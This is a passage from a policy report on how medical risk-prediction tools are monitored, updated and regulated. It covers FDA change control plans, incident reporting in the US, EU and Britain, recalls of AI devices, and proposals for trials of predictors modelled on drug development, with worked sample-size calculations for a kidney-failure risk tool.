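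Apparent accuracy can also fall because the tool is working, as in the low blood pressure example. Fosset and colleagues warn that retraining a sepsis model on successfully treated patients may lead it to rate similar patients as low risk. Doctors who trusted the new version would then stop giving these patients the treatment that had protected the earlier ones.

To distinguish drift from the effects of treatment, hospitals need a record of what clinicians did after each score. Suppose the kidney tool begins to overestimate risk. If it does so only among patients whose doctors started a new drug, treatment is a likely explanation. If the overestimate is just as large among patients whose care did not change, drift is more likely. This comparison gives only a clue, because doctors choose whom to treat and may choose patients who would have done well anyway.

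A hospital could monitor the tool better by continuing to hide the score for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. It could use their outcomes to measure the model's accuracy when nobody acts on the score, and compare them with other patients' outcomes to see whether the tool still helps. But withholding a tool that a trial has shown to save lives is hard to justify. A small group would also produce too few cases of a rare outcome, such as kidney failure, to be informative.

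### From a warning to a new version

Most monitoring plans do not specify when a bad result should lead to a new trial. Fosset and colleagues propose a pathway for deciding. A hospital sets thresholds in advance, such as the largest acceptable decline in calibration. When a measure crosses its threshold, staff pause the tool or return to an earlier version for the affected patients, and look for the cause. What they do next depends on what they need to find out:

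- If they doubt that people followed the monitoring plan, they audit how the plan worked.
- If accuracy has fallen in a way that could harm patients, they correct the model and run a trial that measures both its accuracy and patients' outcomes.
- If a major failure or a change in medical practice makes the tool's basic benefit doubtful, they keep it switched off until a full trial shows that it helps.

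Small changes in calibration that stay within the limits and have no visible effect on patients need only continued monitoring.

An invented sepsis model illustrates the simplest case. Three months after launch, its calibration has worsened in patients aged 70 or over. The system disables alerts for this group, who go back to standard care. Staff discover that a change in the ward's routine has altered the timing of one input. Engineers recalibrate the model and confirm that they may make this change without asking the regulator. They check that the new version is fair to different groups and run it silently for seven days. It then replaces the old version, and weekly calibration plots show that the problem has gone.

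Seven days is enough to find a broken data feed, but probably not to confirm that the predicted risks are right. The University of Michigan's hospital had roughly 55 stays with sepsis per week, across all ages, during the 2018–2019 study. A hospital with that sepsis rate needs about 90 cases to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%, according to the formula from Riley and colleagues. Older patients account for only some of the weekly cases, so the check on them would take several weeks, during which they would have no alerts.

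Fosset and colleagues also want the pathway to include an oversight team with a clinician, an engineer, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative. Most small hospitals could not assemble such a team, so they would depend on the vendor to notice and correct drift.

### Updates that the FDA authorizes in advance

A company that significantly changes an authorized device normally needs the FDA's permission again. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes listed in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the company can later make those changes without a new submission. For a device approved through premarket approval (PMA), the exception applies only if the device remains safe and effective after the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA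 Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps this structure. In the first part, the company describes each planned change. In the second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

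One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients' heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the company can release it and update the label. If the new model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the company cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan did not cover prediction or include a way to test it.

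Comparing every version with the original device also prevents sensitivity from falling gradually over several updates, as it can along a chain of 510(k) predicates.

A change listed in the plan can also fall outside it if the company doesn't test the change as the plan describes. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company that departs from its plan may be selling its device illegally.

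The guidance includes questions that companies should consider about monitoring, such as how they will notice worse performance in some groups of patients and when they will return to an earlier version. Another is whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users about meaningful differences. With the kidney tool, a patient whose risk was 4% in May and 6% in June might seem to be getting worse when only the software has changed.

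*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a type of lung scarring. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in retraining. The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups.

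Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), though the counts disagree. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices for 2024 alone (16.7%), and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 among 295 for 2025 (10%). These two counts total 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years, so the researchers must have searched or classified the devices differently.

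Dabek and colleagues could not say what holds companies back. One possible reason is that companies already have a fairly quick alternative, the Special 510(k), which is a shorter process for some changes to their own devices. In the second quarter of 2026, the median time to a decision was 29 days for Special 510(k)s and 170.5 days for traditional submissions, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

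The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it during the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed this documentation must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU device law. A company could therefore face two different tests of whether the same update needs a new assessment.

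In the United States, the maker of the kidney tool probably needs no plan and could update the tool as often as it likes without telling the FDA, because the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules on such software.

### What makers must report

Device law in all three markets requires makers to report serious harm, with different deadlines:

| Market | What the maker must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
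|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| European Union | Serious incidents, including those that led to harm indirectly | 15 days | 10 days for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
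| Great Britain | Serious incidents | 15 days | The same as in the EU |

US hospitals also have reporting duties, but doctors' offices, where most patients would get a kidney score, do not.

Under US rules, a malfunction includes a failure to meet the device's performance specifications. Drift could therefore be reportable, but only if the maker measures it and thinks a repeat would probably lead to death or serious injury. It is less clear whether companies must look for drift. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said they should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Later that year, the agency asked for public comments, due by December 1, 2025, on how to measure real-world performance (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). It noted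 that companies had tested many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions (Medical Device Network).

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's power to correct problems as strong because the agency can order recalls and require changes. But it describes monitoring after release as weaker than review before release, since the FDA depends heavily on what companies report about their own products.

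EU law requires more active monitoring. Every maker must have a system for collecting data on its device in use. The maker of a class IIa tool must summarize the results in a safety report at least every two years. If the kidney tool fell under the regulation for laboratory diagnostics, its maker would also have to report a significant increase in erroneous results compared with the tool's stated performance. Of these rules, this one is the closest to a duty to report drift, but the maker of a tool that predicts outcomes over five years might take years to notice the increase.

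When the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices in August 2028, makers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Hospitals will have to monitor the system and inform the maker of risks. The Act also has its own incident-reporting rules, but for medical devices these cover only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Physical harm will still be reported under device law.

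Great Britain strengthened its rules in June 2025 and now requires makers of devices in every class to have a surveillance plan, so even the maker of a self-declared class I predictor has duties after sale. But the predictor may have gone on sale without anyone outside the company checking its accuracy, and surveillance results are harder to interpret without a reliable initial measure of accuracy.

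### Recalls of AI devices

In a US recall, the company often corrects a device, for example with a software update, instead of removing it from use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3%). The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error (109 recalls). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended in November 2024.

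The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

That policy may be sensible, but the study does not show that validation prevents recalls. Devices without validation may differ in other ways, such as how many hospitals use them, and wider use gives more chances to find a fault. Wide use could also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study took each device's validation status from FDA summaries, which may omit studies, and it left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the US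 health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

A later analysis suggests that hardware explains part of the pattern. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. It was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for hardware and other factors, the researchers estimated a typical device's chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

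The adjusted gap could be too small, because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and companies reported after release. If poor validation leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor validation on recalls.

For 826 of the 903 devices, the researchers found no report in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, and no safety notice in 18 European countries. Yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalled devices. The researchers matched reports by product and company name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is working. Neither study gives separate results for predictors.

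### Which drug-safety methods suit a risk score

Medicines have a longer-established system for finding harm after release, which begins with reports of suspected side effects. In the United States, companies must report serious and unexpected ones to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts voluntary reports about medicines and devices, including software.

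Adverse-event reports work best when the harm is rare and striking, such as liver failure in a healthy young person a week after starting a drug. A wrong risk score seldom causes anything so recognizable. Suppose a tool for predicting kidney failure gives 1,000 patients a five-year risk of 4% when the true figure is 8%. About 80 of them will develop kidney failure instead of the predicted 40. No single case would look like a software error, because a 4% risk already implies that some patients will develop the condition. Each doctor would see a familiar disease getting worse, years after the score, and would have no reason to file a report. Overestimating the risk might lead only to an unnecessary appointment, which is not a serious injury.

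The FDA acknowledges part of this problem in its guidance on change control plans, where it asks how a company will track diagnostic errors that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. The agency is also combining its databases into a system called AEMS. According to the FDA, it launched AEMS in March 2026 to replace its database of drug reports, among others, and planned to move MAUDE into it in May. This should make reports easier to search, but errors that nobody reports will still be missing.

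Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a medicine raises the rate of a common illness. The maker of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) withdrew it in 2004, after five years on sale. The decisive evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial, in which heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients per year with the drug and 0.8 with placebo. A doctor treating one patient's heart attack could not have seen that difference. Harm from a kidney score would be just as hard to see case by case, so the drug-safety methods worth borrowing are those that compare groups of patients.

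Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to study a serious risk after a drug's approval. The agency has similar powers over some devices, and it used a special control to require the BrainSee study. Such studies suit predictors well because researchers follow every patient, whether or not anyone suspects an error. But a study without a comparison group can show only whether the predictions were accurate.

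Drug regulators also use active surveillance, which does not depend on a doctor suspecting a problem. The FDA's Sentinel system analyses insurance claims and health records from millions of people, so researchers can compare users of one drug with similar people who take another. Software could be easier to study this way than drugs, because a computer can log every score, its version and the time a doctor opened it, while a prescription record does not prove that the patient took the drug. At present, though, researchers can tell from an insurance claim that a patient saw a specialist, but not whether a risk score prompted the visit. They would also need similar patients without scores, who are hard to find once a whole health system has switched the tool on.

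Software that a company controls is easier to withdraw than a drug. Pharmacies have to return tablets, but a vendor can disable a model or restore its previous version in every hospital at once. If researchers found a serious fault in a published formula such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, no company could switch it off, because laboratories, hospitals and websites run their own copies.

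## Proposals to regulate predictors more like medicines

Monitoring can show that a predictor has become less accurate, but not whether it ever benefited patients. Several groups of researchers therefore want predictors to go through a sequence of trials similar to that for medicines. Device makers reply that such rules would keep useful tools from patients. A few proposals take a middle position.

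### Standards and phases modelled on drug trials

Ravi Parikh, Ziad Obermeyer and Amol Navathe made an early proposal in *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine* (2019). They argued that regulators should expect predictive algorithms to show clinical benefit, as drugs must, and suggested five standards:

- Developers measure endpoints that matter in care, such as survival or missed diagnoses, as well as statistical accuracy.
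- They compare the algorithm with an appropriate benchmark, such as doctors' current practice.
- The algorithm works with different hospitals' data and remains accurate there.
- Developers specify the intervention that should follow a prediction.
- Someone audits the algorithm after its release.

The standard on interventions is probably the furthest from current practice. A drug's label names the disease the drug treats, but a predictor's intended use can be simply to help doctors assess risk. If makers also had to specify how doctors should respond to a prediction, researchers would know what to test. REVEAL-HF didn't specify a response, and its alerts made no significant difference to doctors' decisions.

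*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation* (Jacqueline You and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for health systems that install AI tools, and it borrows the four phases of drug development. In phase 1, a hospital checks that the tool is safe by running it on past records, or on current patients without using its output in their care. In phase 2, the hospital tests whether the tool works in a limited live setting. Phase 3 is a wider comparison with existing care, and phase 4 is monitoring. Duke's procedure also has four phases but does not require a comparison with existing care.

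The most detailed plan comes from Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose census found patient-centred trials for only three AI devices. They would tie three phases to FDA clearance:

| Phase | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before clearance | Validation on past data from diverse, representative patients, with their demographics reported |
| 1 | Around clearance | A prospective study of at least 500 patients in working clinics, measuring safety and usability |
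| 2 | After clearance | A trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes such as death or quality of life |

The outcome trial comes after clearance, so the plan is closer to accelerated approval than to the ordinary route for medicines. Abulibdeh and colleagues want insurers and hospitals to share enforcement with the FDA. Insurers would link payment to proven benefit, and hospitals would keep lists of vetted AI tools, much as they do for approved drugs. Abulibdeh and colleagues also suggest that federal research grants could help pay for the phase 1 studies.

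They also want the FDA to require companies to register a prospective trial of every class II or class III AI device before it is cleared. This requirement seems too broad, because class II includes software that only sharpens images.

### Would 2,000 patients be enough?

Abulibdeh and colleagues justify the minimum of 500 patients by noting that nearly three-quarters of the trials they found were smaller. This shows that most companies would have to run larger trials, but not that 500 patients are enough. They say the figure of 2,000 reflects the standard for new medicines. But US drug law sets no minimum number of patients, and many new drugs reach the market with far smaller trials.

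Whether a trial of 2,000 patients is large enough depends on the outcome it measures. With 1,000 patients per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but few predictors could plausibly reduce deaths by a third. The Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert, the best result so far, was followed by a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%. A trial of 2,000 patients would have had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting that effect. For an 80% chance, researchers would need roughly 24,000 patients.

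Randomizing hospitals instead of patients makes the problem worse. With 50 patients per hospital and the intracluster correlation used earlier (0.02), 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. Deaths would then have to fall from 10% to about 5.4% for the trial to detect a benefit reliably.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also expect the trial to reveal differences between groups of patients, such as ethnic groups. A group that makes up an eighth of the participants would have only 125 patients in each arm. Within that group, the trial could detect only a large fall in deaths, such as from 10% to about 2%. Comparing the effect between groups would take even more patients.

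For other outcomes, 2,000 patients may be plenty. A trial of that size could detect a small improvement in a quality-of-life score, about an eighth of a standard deviation, or a fall in hospital readmissions from 20% to about 15%. Under a better rule, the company would name the smallest benefit worth having and calculate the number of patients needed to detect it, as drug companies do.

### The case for lighter rules

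If a tool works, patients it would have saved can die while hospitals wait for a trial. Suppose there are ten new alerts, each covering 1,000 patients a year. Two of them prevent seven deaths a year each, about the effect in the Taiwanese trial. One causes seven extra deaths a year, and the other seven have no effect. Releasing all ten at once would prevent a net seven deaths a year, so withholding them all for three-year trials would result in 21 more deaths.

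Trials can also be too expensive for small companies. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups have short funding cycles, that investors care more about FDA clearance than about patients' outcomes, and that a company may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's rules for monitoring and updating AI already favour vendors with the resources to comply, which could leave the market to a few large companies.

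Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers leave out urgent alerts and specific probabilities so that their software will not count as a medical device. The foundation says this leaves clinicians with weaker tools and patients with worse care.

Many tools carry little risk. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus its monitoring on higher-risk AI devices, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposes universal monitoring requirements and says existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for checking devices, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed and another trade group also asked the FDA to revise its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

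When the FDA opened a consultation on generative AI in August 2026, it linked the work to the Trump administration's priority of getting innovative products to market faster (FDA, 2026). Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said patients and clinicians deserve an approach that safeguards patients and "keeps pace with the rapid innovation".

### What supporters of trials reply

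After three years of trials, hospitals would use only the two of the ten alerts that work and would save 14 lives a year instead of seven. They would make up for the delay six years after the trials began. If hospitals used each alert for a randomly chosen half of their patients during the trials, they would catch up after four and a half years. These figures assume that the trials correctly identify which alerts work and that those alerts stay in use long enough.

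Sean Khozin, who leads the CEO Roundtable on Cancer, argues most strongly for trials. In *AI in Drug Development*, he writes that AI tools that promise clinical benefit "must meet the same evidence standards" as the treatments they would enhance or replace. He thinks tools that promise greater changes to care should undergo more thorough validation. He rejects the view that trials are impractical for AI and recommends adaptive and pragmatic designs.

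Trials in routine care can also be cheap. In the TASTE trial, published in 2013, researchers randomly assigned 7,244 heart attack patients to have a clot sucked out of the artery or to have the usual treatment alone. They took outcomes from a Swedish national registry and found no significant difference in deaths. The trial cost about $300,000, whereas Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal drug trial costs at least $30 million. At TASTE's cost per patient, a trial of 24,000 patients would cost about $1 million. A predictor trial would probably cost more, because TASTE used an existing registry, whereas a software company would have to connect its product to many hospitals' record systems and train their staff.

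Insurers often pay for cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes, as Abulibdeh and colleagues complain. Khozin's advice to investors, that good evidence gives a company a commercial advantage, is therefore doubtful at present. It would be more persuasive if insurers required such evidence.

Lighter rules may shift the cost of testing from developers to hospitals. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* complains that health systems waste time and money testing models that turn out to perform badly, and that they cannot compare basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale. It also asks for simpler device rules, so its complaint is more about missing information than a lack of trials. Lighter rules do not necessarily help small companies either, since Epic's first sepsis model spread partly because hospitals already used Epic's record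 software.

The Reason Foundation assumes that the missing features would have helped patients. Some would have, but two randomized trials of ward alerts found no clear benefit. In January 2026, the FDA decided not to enforce device rules on many non-urgent risk scores, which also weakens the complaint about probabilities, though urgent alerts are still regulated.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, thinks health care is already adopting AI quickly. She co-wrote a report from a 2024 meeting of more than 60 leaders in medicine, law and industry. In Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, she says the systems for evaluating and regulating AI in health care "haven't kept pace".

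### Separate frameworks and conditional authorization

Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, proposes a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks Congress should neither leave these models unregulated nor treat them as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

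Such a law would fill a gap, because the FDA's guidance on decision-support software does not cover home-built predictors. Academic centres also have the patients and statisticians needed to run a trial. But a law limited to these centres would not help the small hospitals that buy ready-made products. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a centre shares its model with such a hospital.

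University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, made a related suggestion in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Regulatory sandboxes let organizations try products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. In a discussion published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Bergman goes further and asks Congress to create a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Funded by developers' fees, the office would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. It would not cover the kidney tool, because a doctor decides what to do with the score.

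Conditional authorization would let a company sell a predictor after showing that it is accurate, provided the company then ran a trial of whether it benefits patients. FDA guidance already allows the agency to authorize a device while questions about its effectiveness remain, if data collected after launch can answer them (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). In Lenz's experience, the agency's device centre has been reluctant to do so. BrainSee is a partial example of conditional authorization, but its required study will not necessarily compare patients whose doctors had the software with patients whose doctors did not.

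The agency is also testing a looser approach in a pilot called TEMPO, where companies can collect real-world data on digital health products while exempt from the usual authorization requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

Under any conditional scheme, the later trial may never finish. Once every hospital has the tool, few patients are left for a comparison group, and the company has little to gain from a result that might be negative. Regulators could reduce both problems by limiting early sales to hospitals in the trial and setting an expiry date for the authorization.

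### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images), not ordinary predictors. Testers can check the kidney tool on a representative sample of patients because it takes a few fixed inputs and returns one number. Generative tools accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same one. The FDA doubts that testing on a representative sample suits these tools, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. As of autumn 2026, the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

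The paper's way of rating risk could still apply to predictors. Its two axes are how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. MedTech Dive noted that the FDA's example of the lowest level of activity is a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event.

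A company would first test its product on standard sets of cases, then confirm the results with clinical evidence. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this evidence could range from a study of past patients' data to a silent trial to a prospective clinical study. The FDA does not think every product needs a prospective study. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

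The FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels correspond to device classes I to III, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper does not address whether these ideas would need new legal powers.

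The consultation drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA, a doctors' group, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In a separate framework for agentic AI (software that plans and carries out tasks), the AMA said that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026).

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and health systems, also supports the two axes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it accepts that they could guide how much evidence a company needs, but does not want them to become a new classification system or determine a device's route to market. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because the line between informing and directing is unclear. It also wants the FDA to test specific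 tasks instead of general "competency", and to explain when a silent trial would be enough.

The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries encourage companies to design products around the rules. Its members would gain from looser boundaries, but the warning is reasonable. Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, a maker can improve its chance of exemption by showing doctors a list of options instead of a single risk estimate, even if the predictions are no more accurate.

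An assessment on the activity axis based only on the software's output would also miss the effect of guidelines, which can turn a bare number into an instruction. Under NICE's 5% threshold, a score of 6% has much the same effect as the words "refer this patient".

### What the kidney tool would have to show

| Scheme | Evidence for the kidney tool |
|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | Better outcomes or decisions than under the current referral rule, with a named response to a high score |
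| You and colleagues | Safe silent running, good performance in a few clinics, then results at least as good as existing care, with monitoring afterwards |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Accuracy in varied past patients, safety and usability in 500 patients, then better outcomes in a trial of 2,000 |
| Gottlieb's separate law | Whatever Congress required, but only if an academic centre built the tool for its own use |
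| Conditional authorization | Accuracy before sale and benefit to patients by a deadline |
| The FDA's two axes | Probably accuracy in past patients or a silent trial, if the agency extended the scheme to ordinary predictors |

The patient numbers in Abulibdeh and colleagues' plan are better suited to testing how the tool is used than how accurate it is. If the Greater Manchester rates applied, a group of 500 patients with scores would include about 48 above the 5% referral threshold, enough to see whether doctors refer them and whether appointments are available. Only about four of the 500 would reach dialysis or a transplant in five to six years, so the study would provide almost no evidence about accuracy.

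The later trial of 2,000 patients would include about 15 kidney failures if it enrolled everyone with a score. If it enrolled only patients above the threshold, it would include about 140, but the smallest reduction it could detect would be 41%, from 7% to about 4.1%. That is slightly more than SGLT2 inhibitors achieve. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting a 40% loss of filtration rate as well as kidney failure, as in Kidney CHAMP. At the rate in that trial's control group, they would need about 2,900 patients per group to detect a 20% reduction within two years, before allowing for clusters and dropouts. A regulator could reasonably make such a trial a condition of continued sale.

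A more basic obstacle in the United States is that Abulibdeh and colleagues tie their phases to FDA clearance, which the kidney tool probably doesn't need. The FDA would have to reverse its policy of not enforcing device rules on such tools before the phases could apply.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about how often untested tools harm patients, and the evidence on this is poor. Recalls show that some AI devices malfunction, but they are little evidence of how often predictors mislead doctors without malfunctioning. If none of the ten alerts in the earlier example were harmful, releasing them all immediately would save 14 lives a year, and trials could only spare staff the eight useless ones. If two were harmful, immediate release would save no lives on balance. Regulators could start to settle the question by funding trials of a random sample of the predictors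 already in use.

Critics and supporters also assume different trial costs. Critics picture a drug company's trial, with its own staff, visits and records, while supporters picture something like TASTE, which used an existing patient registry. Trials would cost closer to what TASTE did if hospitals recorded outcomes in the same format and let software turn a prediction score on or off at random. No single start-up can build that system, so the argument that small companies can't afford trials is a better argument for public investment than against trials.

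The hardest disagreement is over who has to prove what. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, so an untested medicine normally stays off the market. Under the approach AdvaMed prefers, a predictor that satisfies existing rules can stay in use, and someone else has to find evidence of harm. Khozin's rule is a compromise, because a company that claimed only to calculate a risk would have to prove less than one that claimed to prevent kidney failure. But a company could then keep its official claim modest while its advertising or a guideline implied a larger benefit. Regulators would therefore have to judge the tool by how doctors are likely to use it.

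Requiring companies to do the testing also assumes that every predictor has a company responsible for it. For a free formula like the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a public research funder or the health services that use it would probably have to test whether referring patients at a predicted risk of 5% prevents kidney failure.
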